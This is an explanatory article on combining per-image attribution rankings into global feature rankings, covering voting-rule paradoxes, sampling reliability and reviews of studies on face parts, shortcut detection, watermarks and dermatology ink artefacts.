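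| Rule | Eyes | Nose | Eyes outrank the nose when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise majority | p | 1 − p | p > 1/2 |
| Borda count | 2p | 2 − p | p > 2/3 |
| Mean attribution | 0.10 + 0.30p | 0.50 − 0.15p | p > 8/9 |

If p is between 1/2 and 8/9, at least two of these rules disagree. Two auditors who both used Borda on the same model could still rank the eyes and the nose in opposite orders if p were 0.6 in one auditor's dataset and 0.7 in the other's. Neither would have made a mistake, because the ranking depends on the make-up of the dataset as well as on the model.

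An auditor could choose the mix to match the people who will use the system. The ranking would then be relevant to them on average, but it may still not describe any one of them. For example, when p is 0.6, the Borda order is nose, eyes, mouth, which is not the ranking for any individual portrait.

Ranking features by absolute scores can also hide that a feature raises the output in some cases and lowers it in others. In *φ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) prove for tabular data that the feature with the highest mean absolute SHAP value may have no overall direction. In their example, the output depends on the square of a feature, so increasing the feature lowers the output when it is negative and raises the output when it is positive. Similarly, a light background might raise the probability of "wolf" in some photographs and lower it in others.

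### The choice of regions

In the five portraits, the nose beats the eyes by 7 Borda points to 6. If we delete the mouth from every ranking, first place is worth one point and last place none, so the eyes win by 3 to 2. The order of the eyes and the nose stays the same in every portrait. The mouth affected the result because it came between the nose and the eyes in two portraits, giving the nose a two-point lead in each instead of a one-point lead.

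Dividing the mouth more finely has the opposite effect. If the mouth is split into k regions that stay next to each other in every ranking, the eyes outrank the nose under Borda only when p exceeds (k + 1)/(k + 2). This threshold is 1/2 with no mouth region, 2/3 with one, 3/4 with separate upper and lower lips, and 12/13 with eleven regions. A researcher who split the mouth to get more detail about it would therefore also make it harder for the eyes to outrank the nose.

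Splitting the eyes into two regions can matter even more. If each eye gets half of the original score, each has 0.20 in the first three portraits, compared with 0.35 for the nose. The nose then comes first in all five portraits and under every rule. Doh and colleagues used both kinds of division in their work on faces. In practice, the researcher would also have to recompute the attributions for the new regions, which could change the scores further.

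Voting theorists have studied this problem as a failure of a condition that the economist Kenneth Arrow called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires the combined order of two candidates to depend only on how each voter orders those two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists three other conditions, which for images would be:

- The rule can handle any set of per-image rankings.
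- If every image ranks the eyes above the nose, so does the combined ranking.
- No single image always determines the result.

Arrow proved that, except in the simplest cases, no rule for combining rankings meets all four conditions. Researchers therefore can't avoid the problem by looking for a better voting rule.

Pairwise majority does satisfy independence, since it looks at only two regions at a time. But it doesn't always produce a ranking, as three equal groups of images show:

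| Share of images | Per-image ranking |
|---|---|
| One third | eyes, nose, mouth |
| One third | nose, mouth, eyes |
| One third | mouth, eyes, nose |

The eyes rank above the nose in two thirds of the images, the nose above the mouth in two thirds, and the mouth above the eyes in two thirds. No order can agree with all three majorities, a situation called a Condorcet cycle. Although the explanations within each group are identical, the Borda count and the median rank both give a three-way tie, and Kendall's W is 0. Three orders are equally good under Kemeny's rule, so one additional image can decide between them.

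Kemeny's rule usually produces a single ranking when the groups are unequal, but it violates independence. If the groups make up 40%, 35% and 25% of the images, in the order of the table, the Kemeny ranking is eyes, nose, mouth. But the mouth ranks above the eyes in 60% of the images, so deleting the nose would put the mouth first.

Maskin (2022), in *Arrow's Theorem, May's Axioms, and Borda's Rule*, argues that independence is unjustifiably strict and that it makes a voting rule insensitive to how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Arrow impossibility theorem* describes a weaker condition, which lets the collective ranking of two candidates also depend on how many candidates separate them in each voter's ranking. The Borda count satisfies this weaker condition.

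The five portraits give this defence of Borda some support. The nose and the eyes are two places apart where their scores differ by 0.40, and next to each other where they differ by 0.05. But an attribution contains a score for every region, not just an order as a ballot does. Counting the regions ranked between two others is a poor substitute for the difference in their scores, especially when the researcher decides how many regions there are.

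### Too few images

Even with one kind of image, fixed regions and a fixed rule, a sample can give the wrong order by chance. Suppose 60% of the images in a population rank the eyes above the nose. For a random sample with an odd number of images m, the chance that most of the sample has the opposite order is:

P(wrong) = Σ C(m, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4ᵐ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to (m − 1)/2

Here k is the number of sampled images that rank the eyes first of the two, and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of m. The chance is 32% for 5 images, about 15% for 25 and about 2% for 101.

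Far more images are needed when the population is almost evenly split over which of two regions ranks higher. If the eyes rank above the nose in only 52% of the population, a sample of 101 images gives the wrong majority about 34% of the time, and reducing that error rate to 2% takes about 2,600 images. As a rule of thumb, halving the majority's lead quadruples the number of images needed. A full ranking of 13 regions also involves 78 pairs, and a mistake in any of them changes the result.

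The aggregation rule also affects repeatability. If a population has the same mix as the five portraits, a sample of 25 will rank the eyes and the nose in the opposite order from the population about 15% of the time under pairwise majority, 27% under Borda, and less than 0.1% under the mean. The mean is the most repeatable here because the mix is further from the mean's threshold of 8/9 than from the other rules' thresholds, but this isn't evidence that the mean is the right rule.

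Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, give an example from tabular data. They trained a model on bicycle-sharing records and ranked its features by mean absolute SHAP value, once for each of 1,000 separate samples of 50 rows. Two features, the month and whether it was a working day, swapped places between samples. One order appeared in 69.4% of the samples and the other in 29.1%, so a researcher with a single sample would have seen only one of them.

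The SHAP values were exact, so the choice of rows caused all of this variation. Ordinary versions of SHAP and LIME also add sampling noise. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) proposes tests for whether a ranking is correct despite this noise.

### Checking repeatability with split halves and the bootstrap

The simplest check is to divide the images into two random halves, make a combined ranking from each, and compare the two with Kendall's tau. Repeating this for many random divisions shows how much the ranking depends on which images are sampled. In the population where 60% of images rank the eyes above the nose, two samples of 25 images agree on the majority order only about 74% of the time, which should alert a researcher that the ranking is unreliable. Two samples of 101 agree about 96% of the time. The check slightly underestimates the reliability of the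 full ranking, since each half has only half as many images.

It can also mislead when the rule is the median rank. In this invented example with at least four regions, the eyes beat the nose in both halves but lose when we combine them:

| Images | Ranks of the eyes | Ranks of the nose | Median, eyes | Median, nose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 1, 1, 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Second half | 3, 3, 3 | 4, 4, 1 | 3 | 4 |
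| All six | 1, 1, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 1 | 3 | 2 |

This can't happen with the Borda count or the mean, because a region with the higher total in both halves also has the higher total overall. With the median, comparing each half with the full ranking is also worthwhile.

Achara and colleagues resampled the images with the bootstrap. Each resample can include the same image more than once and normally has as many images as the whole dataset. This gives each region a range of ranks, such as "first in 70% of resamples and second in 30%".

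*Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (Hall and Miller, 2009) shows that the standard bootstrap is unreliable near ties, where researchers most need it. Suppose the eyes and the nose are tied in the population under a rule that averages over images. The eyes would come first in half of repeated samples. But in any one sample, one of the two will probably have a small lead by chance. Say the eyes lead by one standard error (the typical size of a chance difference). The bootstrap treats that sample as the population, so the eyes come first in about 84% of resamples. A larger dataset doesn't solve this, because the chance lead and the standard error shrink together.

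Hall and Miller's remedy is to draw fewer images in each resample. With 400 images and resamples of 40, the same chance lead would put the eyes first in about 62% of resamples, much closer to the correct 50%. However, small but real differences also start to look like ties. Hall and Miller suggest a way to choose the resample size, since the best size depends on quantities that are hard to estimate.

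Neuhof and Benjamini instead give each feature a range of possible ranks. For every pair of features, they test whether the average difference in scores is too large to put down to chance, and they make the tests stricter to account for the number of pairs. With n features, a feature's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of features that score clearly higher, and its worst is n minus the number that score clearly lower. If the eyes score clearly higher than both the nose and the mouth, but those two are too close to separate, the eyes rank first and the nose and mouth each rank second or third.

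In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, ranges that should have covered all the true ranks at least 90% of the time did so almost 100% of the time, so they were wider than necessary. Ranges taken directly from a bootstrap were unreliable. Their method applies to any ranking based on averages, so it should work for the Borda count if researchers test the points each region gets per image. It doesn't suit the median rank, and Neuhof and Benjamini warn that the coverage guarantee can fail when a few scores are extremely large.

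A ranking that ties nearly equal items is often more useful than a complete order. Campbell and Moskovitch (2026), in *Local Stability of Rankings*, illustrate this with an invented ranking of universities. The top university would fall to third place with four fewer papers on computer systems, but it would need 17 fewer to fall to fourth. They call a group of nearly equal items, such as these top three, a dense region and suggest treating its members as roughly equivalent. For a face model, the data might support only a ranking that puts the eyes and nose together above everything else.

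### Errors that every image shares

Split halves and the bootstrap can only detect errors that vary from image to image. If an attribution method overrates the nose in every photograph, both halves will contain the same error and agree with each other. We can write a region's score in one image as:

measured score = true contribution + shared bias + random noise

Averaging over more images reduces noise but not bias, so it can make a wrong ranking more consistent. Suppose the true contributions are 0.40 for the eyes and 0.35 for the nose, but the method always adds 0.10 to the nose. The nose then appears to lead by 0.05. If the noise in the difference between the two has a standard deviation of 0.20, averaging over four images wrongly puts the nose first about 69% of the time. With 100 images, this rises to over 99%.

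Integrated Gradients with a black baseline has this kind of bias because it always gives black pixels a score of zero. It would probably underrate dark sunglasses in every portrait, no matter how many the researcher collected.

Combining local rankings by vote can still give an unreliable global ranking. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) describes mathematical results on when many voters make better decisions than a few. The classic version assumes that voters judge independently and that each is right more than half of the time. If each image's ranking independently has only a 40% chance of putting two regions in the right order, a majority of 101 images will be right only about 2% of the time.

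### Frequent words and large regions

In *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) found a shared error of this sort in text classifiers. They used Anchors, which here marks a word as important if the prediction usually stays the same when that word is kept and other words are randomly replaced. Anchors sometimes marks a word by mistake. If it did so 2% of the time, a word like "the" that occurred 10,000 times would collect 200 false marks, while a word that mattered but occurred only 150 times could collect at most 150 marks.

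Dividing by the number of occurrences fixes this but creates the opposite problem, since a word that occurs only once gets a perfect score if it is marked that one time. For toy reviews that a classifier labelled as "not spam", SP-LIME's rule put "it", "the", "to", "this" and "was" in the top ten, alongside "disappointment" and "broke". Averaging over occurrences instead gave a list of rare words, including "narrower", "tipping" and "mouths".

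Mor and colleagues propose a rule that estimates how likely a word is to appear as a true anchor. With the setting they used, it ranks words by:

2 × (the word's share of all marked words) − (its share of all unmarked words)

If "the" made up 3% of the marked words and 5% of the unmarked ones, its score would be 0.01. A word that made up 2% of the marked words and 0.5% of the unmarked ones would score 0.035 and rank higher. In tweets about the pandemic, "corona" was among the top 20 words under SP-LIME's rule but fell to around 750th under the new rule.

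The new rule's advantage is less clear in Mor and colleagues' main test, which deletes the top words from the documents and measures how far the predicted class's probability falls. The average did worse than the other rules, but SP-LIME's rule did about as well as the new one. This isn't very surprising, as the two rules' top-ten lists for the toy reviews share six words. Mor and colleagues argue that the new rule's lists are more useful to a reader, which seems right, but the test didn't measure this.

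The nearest equivalent in images is a region that appears everywhere, such as the background. Researchers usually drop the signs of its scores before averaging, so random errors don't cancel out over many images as they would with the signs kept. If the background has no effect on the model and its scores are pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.10, its mean absolute score is about 0.08, however many images there are. Glasses that contribute 0.50 in the 10% of portraits where they appear would average 0.05 over the dataset and rank below the background.

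The size of a region can cause a similar bias, in a direction that depends on how researchers pool the pixels. Suppose again that the pixel scores are pure noise, independent from pixel to pixel:

| How the region gets its score | Which regions score higher |
|---|---|
| Add the pixel scores, then drop the sign | Large ones |
| Average the pixel scores, then drop the sign | Small ones |
| Drop the signs, then add | Large ones |
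| Drop the signs, then average | Neither |

Averaging first favours small regions because noise cancels less over a few pixels than over many. Neighbouring pixels in real heatmaps often have related errors, which would weaken these effects, but they could still decide near ties. One could check for this by computing the ranking for a model with random weights. If the background still comes first, its position is probably due partly to the procedure.

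### When does a vote recover a true order?

*Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) explains that voting can be used either to find a fair compromise among voters who want different things or to recover one correct order that each voter sees imperfectly. To say "this model relies most on the eyes" is to treat the combined ranking as a discovery, which requires something like the second interpretation.

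Under that interpretation, the best rule depends on the errors voters make. Condorcet assumed that each voter orders any two candidates correctly with the same probability, above one half. Two centuries later, H. P. Young showed that Kemeny's ranking is the most likely true order under this assumption. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the Borda count gives the best estimate for a different pattern of errors. Both results assume that voters err independently and follow the same pattern.

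The median rank has a weaker justification. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that no such pattern of errors exists for the Bucklin rule, which ranks each candidate by how far down the ballots one must go before more than half of the voters have included it. This matches the median rank except in how it treats ties and even numbers of voters. Their proof uses the same effect as the split-half example, where two sets of votes each produce the same order but produce a different one when combined. The median may still summarize well where a region usually ranks, but that is a weaker claim than recovering a true order.

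The five portraits don't fit Condorcet's assumption. If their rankings were noisy copies of "eyes, nose, mouth", orders one swap away from it should be more common than orders two swaps away. But three portraits match it exactly, two are two swaps away, and none are one swap away. With only five portraits this could be luck, but the same proportions among 1,000 would be strong evidence of two separate orders. A researcher can make the same check on real images by plotting the distance from each image's ranking to the combined one.

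In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (ESANN 2026), Xu, Anguita and colleagues tested a similar idea. They combined rankings from ten attribution methods explaining the same image, so their results are only indirect evidence about combining rankings across images. They ranked square patches of 14 × 14 pixels, using two convolutional networks on ImageNet and three medical datasets. They assumed that a ranking becomes exponentially less likely the further it is from the true one.

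They compared combining all ten methods with combining only a few of the best, chosen so that their distances from the combined ranking fitted this assumption. Besides Borda and Kemeny, they tried Reciprocal Rank Fusion, which gives most of its points to the top places, and the Schulze method, which is based on chains of pairwise majorities. To score each ranking, they covered the top 20 patches with an average colour. Lower values are better in the table, which gives the results for ImageNet with ResNet-18. The figures appear to be the accuracy that remained and the share of predictions that didn't change:

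| Rule | Accuracy, all ten | Accuracy, filtered | Unchanged, all ten | Unchanged, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Kemeny | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Reciprocal Rank Fusion | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Schulze | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

On ImageNet, the best single method scored 0.34 on both measures. Combining all ten methods never beat it, while the filtered combinations beat it on accuracy but not on unchanged predictions. On skin images, the filtered combinations beat the best single method on both measures. Xu and colleagues conclude that voting works when the assumption about errors roughly holds, and that ignoring the assumption can give a result worse than the best single explanation. The results mostly support this, but their phrase "consistently provides an improvement" is too strong for ImageNet.

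The filter may also have helped simply by removing the worse methods. A fairer comparison would use equally good methods whose rankings don't fit the assumption. Xu and colleagues also report that training models on separate data to make the explanations more independent made no meaningful difference, but they give the detailed results only in an online repository.

Nobody knows the true ranking, so their check measures distances from the combined ranking instead. This shows whether the rankings cluster around a common order, but not whether that order is true. The same limit would apply to images. If all ten methods underrated dark regions in the same way, their rankings could cluster tightly around the wrong order and still pass the check.

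## What have image studies found by combining rankings?

Researchers have combined region scores across photographs for several purposes. Doh and colleagues did so to learn which parts of a face matter most to a face-verification model, and extended this work a year later. Achara and colleagues compared the combined rankings of several models to detect shortcuts involving gender or sex. Hinns and Martens used what they call Segment Attribution Tables to summarise which parts of a picture a classifier uses. They adapted a measure from *Global Saliency* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2019), which studied a single artefact, the ink that doctors use to mark a biopsy site.

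| Study | Regions | Attribution methods | Combining rule | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face parts, 2024 | 13 parts, including the background | KernelSHAP | Borda count | 200 portraits |
| Face parts, 2025 | Two sets of 13 parts and one of 30 | KernelSHAP, LIME and a third method | Borda count | 750 portraits and 350 pairs for testing |
| OSCAR | Squares, superpixels or 95 brain areas | Mainly Grad-CAM | Median rank | 1,000 portraits, 1,000 chest X-rays, brain scans of 502 people |
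| Segment Attribution Tables | About 12 named parts | Several, including two that pass credit back layer by layer | Mean score or mean rank | 100 per class in the main example |
| Global Saliency | Ink only | Grad-CAM and a gradient method | Mean score | About 1,250 skin photographs |

### Do two face models rank the parts in the same order?

In their 2024 paper, Doh and colleagues tested two versions of a face-verification network called FaceNet. One had learned from the VGGFace2 photographs and the other from CASIA-WebFace. These are the top eight of the 13 parts in each Borda order, with the abbreviations written out:

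| Place | VGGFace2 model | CASIA model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | background | background |
| 2 | right cheek | right eye |
| 3 | left mouth | right mouth |
| 4 | right eye | left mouth |
| 5 | right mouth | left eye |
| 6 | right nose | right cheek |
| 7 | right forehead | right forehead |
| 8 | left eye | left cheek |

The two models' top-eight lists share seven parts, while two random lists of eight out of 13 would share about five. But the order of the shared parts is much less similar. Kendall's tau for them is 0.33, and it drops to 0.07 without the background.

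Models trained on different photographs may rely on different parts, so a difference between their lists isn't necessarily a fault. But Doh and colleagues give no range of uncertainty for any position, so a reader can't tell whether the models really differ or whether another 200 portraits would have changed both lists.

The background's first place is also hard to interpret. The background is everything outside the facial landmarks, including any hair and ears left after cropping. It may also be one of the largest regions, and hiding a large region tends to change the output more. Doh and colleagues correct for size when they later compare two faces part by part, but they don't describe doing so for the ranking.

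It is also odd that the right side of the face usually ranks above the left. In eight of the nine left–right pairs with at least one member in the top eight, the right one ranks higher. The models may be biased towards one side, or the photographs may have more useful detail there because of lighting or pose. Repeating the ranking on mirrored portraits would help to distinguish these explanations.

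The paper checks the part-by-part comparison of two faces but not the combined ranking. In one check, the researchers pasted a piece of one face onto another, and the method then usually marked that area as more similar. The method's marking of some untouched areas changed too, which the researchers attribute to the network treating the face as a whole.

### Testing the order by hiding face parts

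In the 2025 extension, Doh and colleagues compared KernelSHAP with LIME and MAGE. MAGE, developed by members of the same research group, first groups the patterns in the network's last convolutional layer that respond alike. In the version adapted for faces, they rank all the photographs by the distance of each one's vector from zero, then hide one face part in one photograph and count how many places that photograph moves. MAGE produces a ranking for each group of patterns, so they use the Borda count twice, to combine rankings within each image and then across images.

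They tested the combined orders on photographs that they hadn't used to make them. They hid the parts one at a time, from highest-ranked to lowest, and measured how far the output moved from the original. A good order should produce large changes early. For 750 photographs, the output was the 512 numbers that represent each face. For 350 pairs, it was the similarity score between the two faces.

LIME's order did best for both models and all three sets of parts. KernelSHAP's results were average. MAGE did badly at first but overtook KernelSHAP for some models after a few more parts. Every method beat a random order at some point, but this is a weak test because ordering the parts from largest to smallest might have passed it too.

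The researchers present these results as curves and don't print the combined orders. LIME's advantage held across models and sets of parts, but we don't know whether the orders stayed the same. For instance, we can't tell whether the eyes kept their rank when the number of parts rose from 13 to 30.

Doh and colleagues conclude that local methods "may not be stable for a global analysis even after ranking aggregation". That may be true, but their experiment doesn't test it. They class LIME as "global-aware" and KernelSHAP as local, although both explain one image at a time. LIME also explained a single total for each face (the sum of the sizes of its 512 numbers), while KernelSHAP explained each number separately, which could account for some of LIME's advantage. They could have tested stability directly by comparing KernelSHAP rankings from two separate sets of photographs.

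The reliability of the order matters because the order affects the explanation a user sees. In 2024, the researchers showed only the top eight parts, so the ninth was left out. In 2025, they instead multiplied each part's effect on the similarity score by a weight based on its global rank. With 30 parts, the top part gets a weight of 30 and the last a weight of 1. Ignoring the other adjustments, a top-ranked part that changes the score by 0.01 then counts for more than a last-ranked part that changes it by 0.20. An unusual feature that matters for one pair of faces could easily be overlooked this way.

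They also surveyed 61 people, and 78% preferred the named face parts to LIME's superpixels. This is a good reason to use named parts, but the respondents could not tell whether the order was right.

### How OSCAR detects a shortcut

With OSCAR, Achara and colleagues ask an easier question than which region comes first, second and third. They want to know whether a model ranks regions in much the same way as a model trained to recognise gender or sex. They use three models:

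- The **tested model** learns a task from data in which the answer is closely linked to gender or sex.
- The **baseline model** learns the same task from data that are balanced, or nearly so.
- The **attribute model** learns to predict gender or sex from the baseline model's training images.

For the face dataset CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair. The tested model learned from portraits of 4,975 blond women, 4,975 men with other hair colours, and only 25 blond men and 25 women with other hair colours. Guessing hair colour from gender would be right for 99.5% of these portraits.

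Each model gets a median rank for every region over the same test images. Comparing the tested model directly with the attribute model could be misleading, because any two face models might rank the middle of the picture above the corners. Achara and colleagues therefore use a partial correlation, which measures the similarity that remains after removing whatever the baseline's ranks can predict:

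partial correlation = (r(T, A) − r(T, B) × r(A, B)) / √((1 − r(T, B)²)(1 − r(A, B)²))

Here r is the ordinary correlation between two models' median ranks, and T, A and B stand for the tested, attribute and baseline models. If r(T, A) is 0.8 and T and A each have a correlation of 0.9 with B, the partial correlation is −0.05, so the baseline accounts for all of the similarity. If their correlations with B are only 0.5, the partial correlation is 0.73, which suggests a shortcut.

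The other tasks were to find pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in chest X-rays from the dataset CheXpert and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans from ADNI. The ranges below cover different ways of dividing the images into regions:

| Task | Attribute | ResNet-50 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond hair | Gender | 0.96–0.97 | 0.85–0.86 |
| CheXpert, pleural effusion | Sex | 0.90–0.92 | 0.76–0.80 |
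| ADNI, Alzheimer's disease | Sex | 0.89 | Not tested |

These values are high, but the shortcuts were also extremely strong. The more informative test weakened the shortcuts by adding exceptions, such as blond men, until the exceptions made up 40% of the training images. The partial correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the portraits, while accuracy improved in the group where the model did worst. The ordinary correlation was less useful and hardly changed for the X-rays.

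Achara and colleagues also tried a more common test, which checks whether a simple classifier can predict gender from the network's internal numbers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.98 for the ResNet-50 trained on unbalanced CelebA data and 0.97 for the one trained on balanced data. The test could barely distinguish the two models because a network can contain information about gender without using it to recognise hair colour. The rankings did distinguish them, which is a point in OSCAR's favour.

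The narrow ranges in the table are less reassuring than they look, because Grad-CAM produces a coarse 7 × 7 grid on ResNet-50 and every way of dividing the picture reuses the same 49 values. To test significance, Achara and colleagues shuffle the region labels 10,000 times and count how often chance produces such a high correlation. This treats the 256 superpixels as independent evidence, although neighbouring ones share much of the same information, so the test probably overstates the significance of the results.

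### Do the regions that OSCAR finds affect the predictions?

The partial correlation is an average of contributions from the individual regions (apart from a small adjustment to the number of regions), so Achara and colleagues can map where the shortcut seems to be. The CelebA maps highlighted the lower part of the face, while the X-ray maps were more diffuse.

They then used the maps to correct the tested models without retraining them. They reduced the influence of regions linked to gender or sex and increased the influence of regions linked to the task. They made these adjustments using three quarters of the test images and measured the effect on the remaining quarter, rotating the quarters. The table gives the accuracy for the worst group, such as blond men, and compares the real maps with ten shuffled versions:

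| Network and dataset | Unchanged | Real map | Shuffled maps, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% |
| InceptionV3, CelebA | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| ResNet-50, CheXpert | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| InceptionV3, CheXpert | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% |

The first row is strong evidence that the map found regions the model was using, since the map improved predictions for new images and the shuffled maps on average did not. The evidence for InceptionV3 is weaker. For the X-rays, the real maps made little difference or slightly reduced accuracy. Achara and colleagues suggest that pleural effusion appears in different places in different patients, so a fixed map can't emphasise the right area in each X-ray.

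They also trained each type of model 100 times from different random starting points, and the partial correlations were stable for ResNet-50 and InceptionV3. But the regions' ranks could still have changed between runs. If the tested and attribute models both relied on the mouth after one run and on the forehead after another, their correlation could be equally high both times.

Two rankings can also be highly correlated and still differ in many positions. If we swap first place with second, third with fourth, and so on in a ranking of 13 regions, 12 regions move, yet Spearman's correlation with the original order is still 0.97. OSCAR's stability results are therefore good evidence that its test for shortcuts gives a repeatable answer, but much weaker evidence about the position of any one region.

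OSCAR also needs labels for the suspected attribute, and Achara and colleagues haven't yet tested how much misalignment between images the correlations can tolerate.

### Can combined scores expose a rare watermark?

Combining explanations can easily hide a shortcut that affects few images. Hinns and Martens offer two ways to handle a part that is missing from some images. Their relative version averages the part's scores over only the images where the segmentation software found it. Their absolute version gives a missing part a score of zero and the last rank. Suppose the software finds 11 parts in all 100 images and a twelfth, a watermark, in only 20, where it ranks first. The watermark's average rank is 1 in the relative version and 9.8 in the absolute version.

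The absolute version also ranks parts higher when the software finds them easily. When Hinns and Martens applied six attribution methods to 100 photographs of Chihuahuas, the combined rankings largely agreed. They warn that the rankings agreed partly because all six used the same segmentation, which put undetected parts last. They therefore print the relative rank and the number of images beside each part.

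To test whether their tables reveal a shortcut, they trained networks to distinguish horses from zebras and put a watermark in a random corner of some zebra photographs. They varied the share of marked zebras across training sets. They computed attributions with LRP-Z, which passes credit for the output backwards through the network's layers.

The tables showed a clear signal once about 15% of the zebra images, or 7.5% of all the training images, had watermarks. The problem became clear from accuracy only when more zebra images were marked. With 25% marked, the watermark's average rank was about 2.3, but accuracy on marked and unmarked test images differed by only 3.6 percentage points. In the most extreme case, the rank was about 1.5 and the gap was 50 points, because the network classified an animal as a zebra only if the image had a watermark.

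Hinns and Martens take this as evidence that attributions can reveal a shortcut before accuracy does. The result supports that, but a rank of 2.3 may overstate how much the network depended on the watermark at that stage. They note that their attribution maps tend to score the edges of segments highest, and a line of text has many edges. It would have helped to measure how much the predicted probability of "zebra" changed when the watermark disappeared, since that probability can change a lot without altering the predicted class.

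Every test image used for the tables had a watermark, so the shortcut was rare only in training. In an auditor's sample, only two images out of 100 might have one, and the relative average would then depend on just those two. The software was also instructed to look for watermarks, and without that instruction the watermark might never have appeared as a separate part. The test therefore shows that the tables can confirm a suspected shortcut, but not how often they would reveal one nobody suspected.

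### Artefacts that were already in the data

Hinns and Martens also used photographs of people doing things in typical surroundings, such as climbing on rock walls or fishing by water. They compared a network trained on these with one whose training data included other surroundings, and made a table for each network for three of the six activities. The person ranked first in only one of the six tables. For all three activities, the person was more important to the second network than to the first, while rock, water and sea were generally less important. These differences were in the expected direction, but the second network was also trained on randomly cropped and flipped images, which may explain part of the change.

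Pfau and colleagues studied skin photographs, which have the advantage that the artefact, ink, was not planted. Ink appeared in 48% of the photographs of moles, 58% of those of melanoma and 76% of those of actinic keratosis, a type of precancerous patch. For each class, the researchers averaged the attribution scores of the ink pixels. They compared a network trained on these data with one trained on a version in which 66% of the photographs in every class had ink.

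Balancing the data more than halved the variance between classes in the ink scores, from 0.007 to 0.003, but the reduction wasn't statistically significant (P = 0.33). The original network gave ink its highest scores for melanoma, although ink appeared more often in images of several other diagnoses. To explain this, Pfau and colleagues suggest that ink may look like dark skin pigment, but they haven't tested the idea.

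They also checked whether ink scores could predict mistakes. They measured accuracy on the photographs with the lowest ink scores, then kept adding photographs with higher scores. For most diagnoses, accuracy fell as photographs were added (Kendall's tau = −0.89). For melanoma and seborrheic keratosis (a harmless growth), it rose (tau = 0.81). They conclude that the network treats ink as evidence for these two diagnoses. The results fit this conclusion, but the reported P values of less than 0.0001 are probably far too small, because each set of photographs contains all the previous ones.

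The choice of score also mattered. With all diagnoses pooled, two combinations of attribution map and summary score did not predict mistakes, possibly in part because the opposite trends cancelled out.

Their most convincing evidence comes from a test that didn't use attributions. They replaced everything except the ink with a uniform colour, which hid the lesion completely. The original network still gave the same diagnosis for 52% of the photographs, while the balanced one switched to "Other" for 79%. A network trained only on ink did no better than always guessing the most common diagnosis, so the ink contained little useful medical information.

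### Finding one cue is easier than ordering every region

The best results in these studies concern a single strong cue, such as gender or a watermark. To be found, the cue only has to stand out from the other regions or differ clearly between two models. A complete ranking also requires ordering the lower-ranked regions that are close in importance. In the 2024 study, for example, the background ranked first for both face models, but the orders of the other parts they shared were almost unrelated.

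| Study | What the researchers checked | What they left unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Face parts, 2024 | Whether comparisons of two faces respond to pasted-in parts | Whether other portraits give the same order |
| Face parts, 2025 | Whether hiding the top parts in new portraits changes the output more than a random order does | Whether the order itself repeats |
| OSCAR | Whether correlations survive resampling and retraining, and whether the maps help on new images | Whether each region keeps its rank |
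| Segment Attribution Tables | Which differences in average rank are statistically significant, and how common a watermark must be | Whether a separate sample gives the same ranking |
| Global Saliency | Whether ink scores follow bias in the data and predict mistakes | Any region other than ink |

The significance tests in the Segment Attribution Tables come closest to testing the order of the parts. They compare the parts' ranks across 100 photographs and group parts whose average ranks are too close to tell apart. But Hinns and Martens first discarded mislabelled and ambiguous photographs, so the results may not hold for a typical sample. Some of the significant differences may also reflect how often the software found each part.

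Only the 2025 face study and OSCAR's correction experiment tested whether a combined result was useful for images that hadn't helped to produce it. None of the five studies reports making a complete ranking from each of two separate sets of photographs and comparing the two rankings. Doh and colleagues could have done this in 2024 by dividing their 200 portraits into two groups of 100, without computing any new attributions.

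## Does the combined ranking describe the model?

A repeatable combined ranking can still be wrong about the model. Researchers have to check it against the model's behaviour, for example by removing the highest-ranked parts and recording how much the output changes. Much of this evidence comes from text and tabular data, so only some of it applies to images.

### Removing the highest-ranked words

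Van der Linden and colleagues tested three rules for combining LIME scores on text classifiers: LIME's own global importance (the total that SP-LIME uses), the average over nonzero weights, and the class-weighted version, which gives less weight to words that matter for many classes.

They used two neural networks. One labelled sentences from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews as positive or negative, with 85% accuracy. The other sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics, with about 75% accuracy.

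From each document, they removed the word with the highest global rank, then the next highest, and so on, up to 20 words per sentence or 50 per post. They scored each ranking by how far the probability of the originally predicted class fell:

score(K) = (1/(K + 1)) × Σ [f(x₀) − f(xₖ)], summed over k from 0 to K

Here x₀ is the original document, xₖ is the document without its k highest-ranked words, and f is the probability. They averaged this score over all the documents. A ranking scores higher if it puts the influential words first. Suppose a review's probability of being positive is 0.90, falling to 0.60 without "excellent" and to 0.55 without both "excellent" and "food". Removing "excellent" first gives a score of (0 + 0.30 + 0.35)/3, or 0.22. If removing "food" first lowers the probability only to 0.85, that order gives (0 + 0.05 + 0.35)/3, or 0.13.

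On both tasks, LIME's global importance scored only slightly higher than a random order, and removing its top few words had no more effect than removing random ones. Both alternatives did better, especially for the first words removed. The plain average was slightly better than the class-weighted version on the reviews, while the class-weighted version had a clearer lead on the newsgroup posts. Van der Linden and colleagues conclude that the choice of combining rule matters and that LIME's global importance doesn't reliably represent the model's behaviour.

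The likely reason is that this rule favours frequent words. In the researchers' plots of the top ten words for eight of the topics, LIME's rule had picked common words and punctuation marks, sometimes the same ones for several topics. Removing words in this order would delete a post's commas before the words that decided its topic.

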